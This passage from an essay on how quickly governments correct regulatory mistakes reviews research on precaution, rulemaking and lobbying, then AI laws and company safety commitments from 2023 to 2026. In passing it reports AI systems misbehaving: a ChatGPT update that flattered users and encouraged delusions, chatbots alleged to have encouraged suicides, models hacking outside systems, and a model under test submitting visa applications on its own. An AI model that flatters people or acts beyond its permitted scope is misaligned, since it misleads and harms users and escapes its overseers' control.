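Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they did not find more false positives because their criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as "real". In some cases, he argued, they had accepted a statistical association as proof of cause. In others, they had treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value, or had assumed that children were swallowing contaminated soil and treated that assumption as evidence that dioxin was a real danger.

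Cox is right that the sorting favoured regulation, though the 32 unsettled cases may matter more than the ones he attacked. The 4 false positives are about 5 percent of the 77 cases that remain after leaving out the 11 alarms that led to no regulation. If half of the unsettled risks turn out to be harmless, the share rises to 26 percent. Scientists can rarely be confident that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. This definition of a false positive protects regulations by requiring proof of safety, much as Robert Kehoe defended leaded gasoline by demanding proof of harm.

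The definition also leaves out rules that are far too strict for a small but real risk, which are probably more common than rules against imaginary risks. The treatment of nuclear power is especially weak. Hansen and Tickner defend the long halt in American reactor building partly by pointing out that nuclear electricity was expensive. High cost is a good reason for a utility not to build a reactor, but it doesn't show that the licensing rules were sensible.

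Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they are confident that genuine false positives are few. They suggest that companies complain of over-regulation as a strategy, and that agencies already try so hard to avoid false positives that they seldom make one. Both explanations are plausible. The 88 cases at least show that many famous complaints about needless regulation were wrong or premature.

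### Rare mistakes can still last a long time

The asymmetry thesis is about how long mistakes last, so counting them cannot test it. A government might make twenty profitable mistakes for every burdensome one and still take fifty years to correct the latter. Hansen and Tickner write that over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but they did not measure how quickly.

Their four false positives allow a rough check. Two of them did not burden an industry. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus to destroy much of the crop, as had happened the year before, but the damage never came. In March 1976 President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Officials suspended the programme that December, after reports that the vaccine was causing a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never arrived. Both mistakes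 ended within about a year, mainly because a single season was enough to reveal them.

The other two did burden companies. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Dieters and soft drink companies protested, and within about eight months Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that saccharin does not cause cancer in people as it does in rats, but the label remained until December 2000. The history of food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, was similar. The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and it approved no further uses until 1983, when it allowed irradiated spices.

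| Mistake | Years from the decision or first warning | Years from an official finding |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin label | 23 | Less than 1 |
| Food irradiation | 15 | 2 |
| Leaded gasoline, to the first health-based limit | 53 | 2 |

The official findings for the first two are the removal of saccharin from a federal list of suspected carcinogens in May 2000 and a World Health Organization review of irradiation in 1981. By that measure, officials corrected all three mistakes at about the same speed. Most of the difference arose earlier, while people were still establishing the facts. For lead, the industry paid for most of the research at that stage. Two cases of over-regulation are far too few for a conclusion, but they don't support the idea that officials catch it quickly.

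### Who gets rules changed

Studies of rulemaking avoid some of these problems because researchers can study every rule of a certain kind, famous or not. An American agency usually publishes a proposed rule, accepts public comments, and explains in the final rule how it responded to the important ones. Researchers can therefore see who asked for which changes and which of those the agency made.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined 90 EPA rules that limit toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building and coke ovens. These were nearly all the rules of this kind that the EPA had issued. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA recorded an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. After the proposal was published,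 industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 percent. Public interest groups sent no comments on about half the rules.

The average rule drew 22 significant criticisms or requests, and the EPA made changes in response to 13. Of these changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

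Most of that imbalance arose because commenters who wanted weaker rules made more requests, about 16 of the 22 judging by the averages. If the EPA had accepted both kinds of request at the same rate, nearly three-quarters of its changes would still have weakened the rules. This is stronger evidence for Olson's view that scattered victims have trouble organising than for the view that officials give in to business. The law also makes it easier to delete a requirement than to add one, because an agency that adds something substantial after the comment period may have to publish the rule again and take new comments.

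The imbalance continued after the rules were final. The EPA revised 70 percent of them at least once, and revised those about five times on average, usually without inviting comments. About 13 percent of the revisions were delays, exemptions or similar relief. Lawsuits and formal requests to reconsider a rule were more evenly balanced. Industry alone challenged nine rules, public interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged seven. But an environmental group that wins changes at one stage can lose them at the next. Wagner and colleagues cite a rule on wood preservatives studied by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese. 267 individuals and groups commented on the rule, but only three went to court. The environmental groups were not among the three, and the settlement undid some of what they had won.

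The figures on changes are less reliable than those on contacts. Law students sorted the changes into weaker and stronger, and their agreement score on one category was only 0.36, when researchers usually want at least 0.75. They could not reliably separate large changes from trivial ones. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to retreat. Some of the deleted requirements were presumably useless, in which case the agency was correcting burdensome mistakes before they took effect. Wagner and colleagues showed that firms take part far more than their opponents and get more of the changes, but we can't tell from their method which changes were improvements.

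Other studies of rulemaking mostly agree. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee published a study of 40 less prominent rules from four agencies. Business sent 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups 6 percent. The final rules tended to move towards what business commenters had asked for, but not towards what others wanted. Marissa Golden, who studied a smaller set of rules in 1998, found no such tendency. The agencies she studied made few major changes, and when they made changes they tended to side with commenters who already supported the proposal.

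Important rules also go to the White House for review, where groups can lobby again. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analysed more than 1,500 of these rules. A rule was more likely to change during the review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Groups can also seek influence through legislators. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns aimed at agencies, links a coalition's success to the number of members of Congress it mobilises. It also reports that legislators side disproportionately with coalitions led by business. This fits Hall and Miler's account of the fight over smog and soot. However, a coalition that is likely to win may also find it easier to attract legislators.

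### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

Business looks weaker in the best-known study of lobbying in Washington. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues chose lobbyists at random from the federal register and asked each of them about the latest issue they had worked on, so that the sample would not depend on which issues became famous. *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. The sample contained 98 issues from 1999 to 2002 and 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome. The team interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for four years.

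*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) reported that about 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns it covered failed to change policy. Differences in money, staff and other resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich organisations often oppose each other. Only about a quarter of the pairs of opposing sides had mostly business groups on one side and mostly citizen groups on the other. Citizen groups also had powerful allies. Hojnacki and colleagues found members of Congress on about 81 percent of the sides led by citizen groups and 73 percent of those led by business. That is the opposite of the pattern in the study of pressure campaigns, perhaps because the lobbyists in this sample had registered to lobby Congress and many of their issues were bills rather than agency rules.

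If resources matter little and existing policy usually survives, inertia explains the persistence of mistakes better than business power does. Baumgartner and colleagues reply that existing policy already reflects earlier fights, so a group that won in the past can now do well just by preventing change. A company that got a favourable rule thirty years ago may need only one lobbyist to keep it. The data cannot show how much of the status quo came about this way, because the team began following each issue in the middle of its history.

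The method also misses mistakes that nobody is lobbying about. The neighbours of a factory that leaks a solvent do not appear in the federal lobbying register, and if they have not noticed the harm, the company has no reason to hire a lobbyist. Business probably has its greatest advantage in such cases. The book also raises a problem for Lindblom's faith in small steps, because when policy changed, it usually changed a great deal.

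Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) examines 2,364 issues that united business over four decades, which Smith identified by the positions the US Chamber of Commerce took. These tended to be prominent issues that the public and its elected officials were following, and that attention limited what business could get. As Olson predicted, firms seem to have more influence over obscure matters that affect one industry than over large questions that affect them all.

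The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports evidence from policy historians that also counts against business dominance. When the historians credited interest groups with a significant policy change, they often named groups that claim to represent the public, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. But historians of policy change mostly study changes that happened, so they are unlikely to credit a company whose main achievement was keeping Congress from voting on a bill.

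### Gilens and Page

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a comparison that newspapers widely reported as proof that the United States is an oligarchy. They used 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. Then they estimated how well the outcome followed the views of people with middle incomes, the views of people richer than 90 percent of Americans, and the positions of powerful interest groups. They measured the last of these as:

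net support = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

The logarithm makes the eleventh group on a side count for less than the second, and a group with only a mild opinion counts as half. The researchers reported these chances of adoption, each time holding the other two influences at a neutral level:

| Whose support varied | Adoption with low support | Adoption with high support |
|---|---|---|
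| People with middle incomes | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent people | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

The adoption chances for interest groups give a very rough idea of speed. If a proposal had the same chance of adoption every year, a 16 percent chance over four years would mean an average wait of 23 years, and a 47 percent chance would mean 7 years. These averages are probably too short, because most adoptions came within the first two years. The interest groups included unions, gun owners and pensioners as well as businesses. When Gilens and Page separated business groups from mass-membership groups, the positions of business groups predicted outcomes about twice as strongly.

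Critics have mostly attacked the finding about ordinary citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien calculated that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income Americans 47 percent, a gap too small to suggest oligarchy. Omar Bashir used simulations to show that when two groups hold such similar views, Gilens and Page's statistical method can easily miss the influence of one of them. Gilens and Page had themselves noted that ordinary people often get what they want because richer people want it too.

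These objections are convincing, but they weaken the result about interest groups less, and that result matters more for the asymmetry thesis. Gilens and Page found almost no relation between the positions of interest groups and the views of either income group, which makes their effects easier to separate. A bigger problem is that lobbies may choose fights they expect to win. Gilens and Page also studied only groups with a reputation for power and ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They included only proposals prominent enough for a poll, which would have excluded a 1958 dispute over the lead content of gasoline.

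Gilens and Page's results are closer to those of Baumgartner and colleagues than they seem. Gilens and Page found that all three influences together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Interest groups can triple a proposal's chance of success and still leave most outcomes unexplained. Both teams also found that existing policy is hard to change. In Gilens and Page's data, even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only 43 percent of the time.

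### The missing test

None of these studies assess whether the proposals were good, so their results do not separate failures to correct a mistake from the defeat of a bad bill or the weakening of a bad rule. They also measure whether policy changed, or in which direction, rather than how long it took to change after the evidence became clear.

The US Government Accountability Office came closer in 2012, when it timed 58 workplace safety and health standards issued between 1981 and 2010. They took almost eight years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. But the auditors started counting when work on a standard began, which may have been long after the first good evidence appeared. They also left out standards that were never finished, and did not compare the 58 standards with rules that agencies repealed because industry found them useless.

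A proper test would draw cases at random from official lists, such as every substance a scientific panel reviewed in certain years and every regulation government auditors examined. Experts would then judge which cases were policy mistakes on the evidence now accepted, ideally without knowing how long each one lasted. A separate team would use records from the time to decide whether firms stood to gain or lose from correcting the policy. Researchers would look up the dates only after both groups had finished.

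Some of the mistakes would still be in force, and the researchers would have to count them too. Suppose they follow ten burdensome and ten profitable mistakes for twenty years. Officials repair all ten of the burdensome ones, after eight years on average. They repair only five of the profitable ones, after six years on average. Anyone who looked only at finished repairs would conclude that officials fix profitable mistakes faster. A better measure is:

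yearly repair rate = number of repairs ÷ total years the mistakes stood unrepaired

The burdensome mistakes stood for a total of 80 years, and officials repaired them at a rate of 12.5 percent a year. The profitable ones stood for a total of 130 years, including twenty years for each of the five left unrepaired, and their repair rate was 3.8 percent a year. Officials therefore repaired the burdensome mistakes more than three times as fast.

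The study would have to be large. With equal numbers of each kind, researchers who want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual standard of statistical significance, need roughly this many finished repairs:

repairs needed = 31 ÷ (ln of the ratio between the two repair rates)²

If officials repair one kind of mistake twice as fast as the other, a study needs about 65 repairs to detect the difference. If they repair it only 1.5 times as fast, the study needs about 190. Suppose one listed item in ten is a mistake and officials have repaired half of the mistakes. A study would then need a list of 1,300 items to find 65 repairs, and researchers would have to look into the history of each item. That workload may be why scholars have preferred to study individual cases such as lead and tobacco.

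The list must also include products the panel declared safe. A panel that reviewed leaded gasoline in 1950 would probably have relied on Kehoe and cleared the product. Researchers who sampled only the hazards the panel confirmed would miss mistakes that firms prolong by controlling the evidence.

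## AI rules and company commitments since 2023

Nobody can yet run that kind of study on AI policies, because no official body has established which ones were mistakes. But governments and companies have changed many of the policies they adopted or proposed since 2023. The dates show how long changes took when they eased burdens on firms and when they cost firms money, although in almost every case someone credible denies there was a mistake.

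### Changes that relieved firms

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ruled out a pause the next day but proposed one in November.

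The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the postponement in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The member states gave final approval by the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The companies got most of what they wanted within a year of asking, with the duties now starting in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

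The supposed mistake was a deadline that came before the technical standards were ready. If a company follows the EU's official standards, the law presumes that it complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep up to date, explains that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The late standards were a good reason to delay the deadline. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that just over half the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. This doesn't show that they stalled on purpose, since firms that wanted legal certainty had reason to hurry.

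Critics disagree about what the mistake was. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU only delayed the problem. More than a hundred civil society groups supported the duties and thought the mistake was postponing them. The same amendment also added a burden by extending the Act's restrictions to AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes.

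Colorado took longer to relieve firms. In May 2024 it became the first American state with a broad AI law, which required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked the legislature to revise it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that legislators tried twice but only delayed its start from February to June 2026. A working group that Polis set up then wrote a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost word for word. Meanwhile, the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had joined a lawsuit against the old law, and a federal court suspended its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026).

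Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026, about two years after the original, and it takes effect in January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between consumer advocates and companies worried about the cost. Many in the industry predicted that the first law would drive technology firms away. The first law never took effect, so nobody can check that prediction or the prediction that it would reduce discrimination.

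In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have set expensive rules for developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The veto came less than eight months after the bill was introduced. Newsom argued that the bill covered the largest models even when they did nothing risky and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. Supporters replied that the largest models were the most likely to have dangerous new abilities. Both arguments are reasonable, and the veto also suited the companies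 that had opposed the bill.

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had called it a barrier to innovation, while its defenders thought the reporting cost companies little and gave officials information they could not get otherwise. A president can revoke an order alone, so the quick revocation may reflect the change of party more than any pressure from business.

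Companies can revise their own policies even more easily. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with published safety plans and risk reports, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. That may be true, but Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, though it said it would announce any such change publicly.

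### Attempts to override state laws

AI companies have so far mostly failed to get the relief many of them want most, a federal law that overrides state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. OpenAI, Google and Meta had argued for a single national standard, but Anthropic opposed the provision, as did many governors and attorneys general of both parties.

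In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, Londono (2026) makes a serious case for an override, arguing that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating and that a federal AI law should replace it. Opponents objected in 2025 that Congress had no federal rules to put in place of the state ones. The override proposed then would have made the mistake of having too few rules very hard to correct anywhere in the country for ten years. Tobacco companies had obtained this kind of protection from stricter local rules in many states.

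Efforts to block state AI laws continued after the lopsided vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court, and the department joined the Colorado case four months later. In June 2026 two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years as part of a federal framework. A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opponents of an override have to defeat every attempt, because one success is enough to enact it.

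### Changes that cost firms money

Newsom signed a weaker California law, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 leaves out the audits and shutdown mechanism that SB 1047 would have required. Anthropic endorsed the law, while some trade associations complained that it would add to the patchwork of state rules. The leading companies were already publishing safety plans, so the law probably costs them little. SB 53 took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. That is how long California took to correct what supporters saw as a mistake, the lack of any legal duty to disclose these risks.

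New York's RAISE Act was weakened in the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors objected that it would drive AI work out of the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreed version has no ban on release and cuts the maximum fines by 90%. It takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after the bill was introduced.

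The quickest costly correction was OpenAI's reversal of its own GPT-4o update. On 25 April 2025, the company updated the model, which most ChatGPT users were using, and the new version flattered people absurdly, praising bad business plans and encouraging some users' delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days. It said it had given too much weight in training to users' ratings of single answers. Some of its testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results looked good.

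Hardly anyone defended the update, and OpenAI could restore the previous week's version without legislation. Withdrawing the update also cost OpenAI little, since subscribers kept paying. The older GPT-4o, which many people also found too flattering, was harder to give up. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it to paying users within days because they protested, and retired it only in February 2026. By then, several families had sued, claiming that the model had encouraged suicides, which OpenAI disputed. Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o, so the company's profits are not the only explanation for the delay.

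Chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners raised a similar problem. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It said they were less than a tenth of its users, which limited the business it gave up. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. But Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He feared it would amount to a complete ban for minors. As with social media, people dispute how many children these products harm and whether they help some lonely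 children.

In April 2026 Anthropic avoided a possible mistake by not selling its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, widely. It judged the model so good at hacking that it offered it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Two months later Anthropic released a comparable model to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker one. Sceptics suspected that the warnings about Mythos were partly advertising. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction brought Anthropic publicity and goodwill from large customers, but it also postponed sales, and no law required it.

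### The White House accord

Since revoking the Biden order, the Trump administration has asked companies for voluntary measures. A June 2026 order invited them to give security agencies up to 30 days of early access to their most capable hacking models. The order gave the government no power to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

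On 29 September 2026, after a run of safety failures at AI companies, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip maker Nvidia, and xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

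In October the task force that oversees the accord told companies to report incidents. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The State Department was very likely to notice those applications, but the government would not learn of a model misbehaving only inside a company's own computers unless the company reported it.

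The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

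These deadlines are short but easy to meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could satisfy the December commitments before any auditor has examined a model. The pledges also remain voluntary. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, treated the job as done. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules.

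### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. On the same day, two founders of OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass humans and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

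Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies build it. He thinks responsible companies can get others to follow their example, since recruits and customers favour them, but he admits that competition also pushes companies to cut corners. Only a law would bind all of them. He opposes a complete halt to AI development because he expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

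Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use the government to hold back its competitors. He had given his reasons in the preceding months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they feared it. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace product liability. In his view, lawsuits and customers already discipline the companies. He also questioned the independence of METR, which evaluates AI models.

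In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that it would regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and so eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. A rough estimate supports him on this point:

cost of training = calculations ÷ calculations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

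An AI chip of the kind common in 2024 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations an hour and rents for perhaps $2 an hour. At that rate, reaching the threshold would cost about $14 million. If the cost of computing halves every two years, that falls to $3.5 million after four years, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But legislators can easily fix this flaw. California's law sets the threshold ten times higher and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

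Sacks's other arguments are weaker. If Anthropic slowed down alone, customers would go to OpenAI, and if the two agreed to slow down together, they might well break the antitrust law that he refuses to suspend. Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and no company could pay for a real catastrophe. Still, his suspicion is natural when a company helps write the rules for its own industry. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests the same motive. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

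Capture explains some of the proposals better than others. An antitrust exemption would benefit the leading companies, and detailed paperwork is easier for a large firm than for a small one. But a mandatory wait between models would hurt the leading company most and give the others time to catch up. Anthropic could still gain overall if customers came to see the approved companies as the safe ones. A rule can both help an incumbent and correct a real mistake, as the tobacco law that Philip Morris supported probably did. So Amodei's motives, whatever they are, don't determine whether Congress should adopt his proposals.

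The asymmetry thesis predicts that Congress will act soon if the leading companies would profit from regulation, because the lack of it is then a mistake that burdens them. If regulation would cost them money, the thesis predicts that Congress will be slow. Early signs favour delay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But because the proposal splits the industry, it is a poor test of what business as a whole can achieve.

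### Evidence on lobbying

AI companies have quickly increased their lobbying. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though this covered many subjects besides AI. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that technology companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels by 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier.

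Election money is larger and probably more intimidating. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Legislators therefore face AI-funded groups on both sides, although the opponents of regulation started with much more money.

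Spending figures do not show what the lobbyists achieved, but documents are sometimes more informative. In 2023 *Time* magazine obtained a paper in which OpenAI had argued to European officials that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves. The final AI Act did not treat them that way, though the officials may have agreed with the argument on its merits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation in the same period. He could have held both positions sincerely, wanting strict rules for future models and light ones for the models of the time.

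Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how companies influence rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and away from others), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. That ordering is plausible, but it reflects the beliefs of a small group, some of whom may have been repeating one another.

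### Comparing the times

The dates so far do not show that firms get relief faster than they lose money.

| Change | Effect on firms | Counted from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU postpones high-risk duties | Relief | Companies' request, July 2025 | 12 months |
| Colorado rewrites its law | Relief | Governor's request, May 2024 | 24 months |
| California vetoes SB 1047 | Relief | Bill's introduction, February 2024 | 8 months |
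| Trump revokes the Biden order | Relief | Order, October 2023 | 15 months |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Relief | Pledge, September 2023 | 29 months |
| Congress overrides state AI laws | Relief | House vote, May 2025 | Over 18 months, unfinished |
| California requires safety plans | Cost | First bill, February 2024 | 23 months |
| New York requires safety plans | Cost | Bill's introduction, March 2025 | 22 months |
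| Senate rejects the ban on state rules | Cost | House vote, May 2025 | 40 days |
| OpenAI withdraws the flattering update | Cost | Release, April 2025 | 4 days |
| Character.AI restricts minors | Cost | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 13 months |

The starting points differ, so small differences in the last column are not meaningful. The table omits Anthropic's restriction of Mythos because it applied from the first day, and the White House accord because its deadlines have not yet passed. The two fastest changes restored an earlier situation, which is usually easier than creating a new one. Any advantage for business may show more in the size of the changes than in their speed. The California and New York laws lost their most expensive requirements before becoming law, but Colorado's revision kept some duties that firms disliked.

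Three years is also too short to observe the slow corrections that the thesis is about. Suppose governments repair 25 percent of burdensome mistakes and 5 percent of profitable ones each year:

share repaired within three years = 1 − (1 − yearly repair rate)³

By now they would have repaired 58 percent of the burdensome mistakes and only 14 percent of the profitable ones. Yet the finished repairs would look about equally quick, averaging 1.3 years for the burdensome mistakes and 1.5 years for the profitable ones.

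A delay may also be sensible, as some of the delay over social media may have been. Suppose an AI rule would cost firms €1 billion a year and has an even chance of preventing either €3 billion of harm a year or none. It would prevent €1.5 billion of harm a year on average, so it is worth having. But if waiting a year would reveal which is true, and the rule would be hard to repeal, waiting is better. The government gives up an expected net benefit of €0.5 billion in the first year and avoids an even chance of wasting €1 billion in every later year. If the government could easily repeal the rule, it should adopt it at once and drop it if it proved useless.

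The argument for waiting also depends on learning something during the delay. Europe was waiting for technical standards, the first of which have now appeared. Colorado's postponements gave legislators time to negotiate but produced no evidence about whether the original law would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away.

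## Whether muddling through would catch AI safety mistakes in time

OpenAI hopes to learn how to make AI safe mainly by releasing it in small steps. In 2019 the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because it expected AI to become powerful in one sudden jump. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, explains that the company now expects steady progress. It therefore practices what it calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases each model, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one.

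Lindblom's reasons for preferring small steps apply to AI safety almost unchanged, as long as the steps stay small. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among possible failures and says it may restrict some future models to trusted users.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reports that he argued the statement makes OpenAI more likely to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be close to the standard of proof that Robert Kehoe applied to leaded gasoline. The statement contains no such rule, and in it OpenAI promises to act before risks fully appear, so Brundage's complaint is about whether OpenAI will favor release when the evidence is unclear.

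### The hopeful case

The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader case for optimism. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. A company will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so dangerous faults should show up while the stakes are low. Badly controlled AI also makes too many errors to be good business. Narayanan's slides for the essay sum up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

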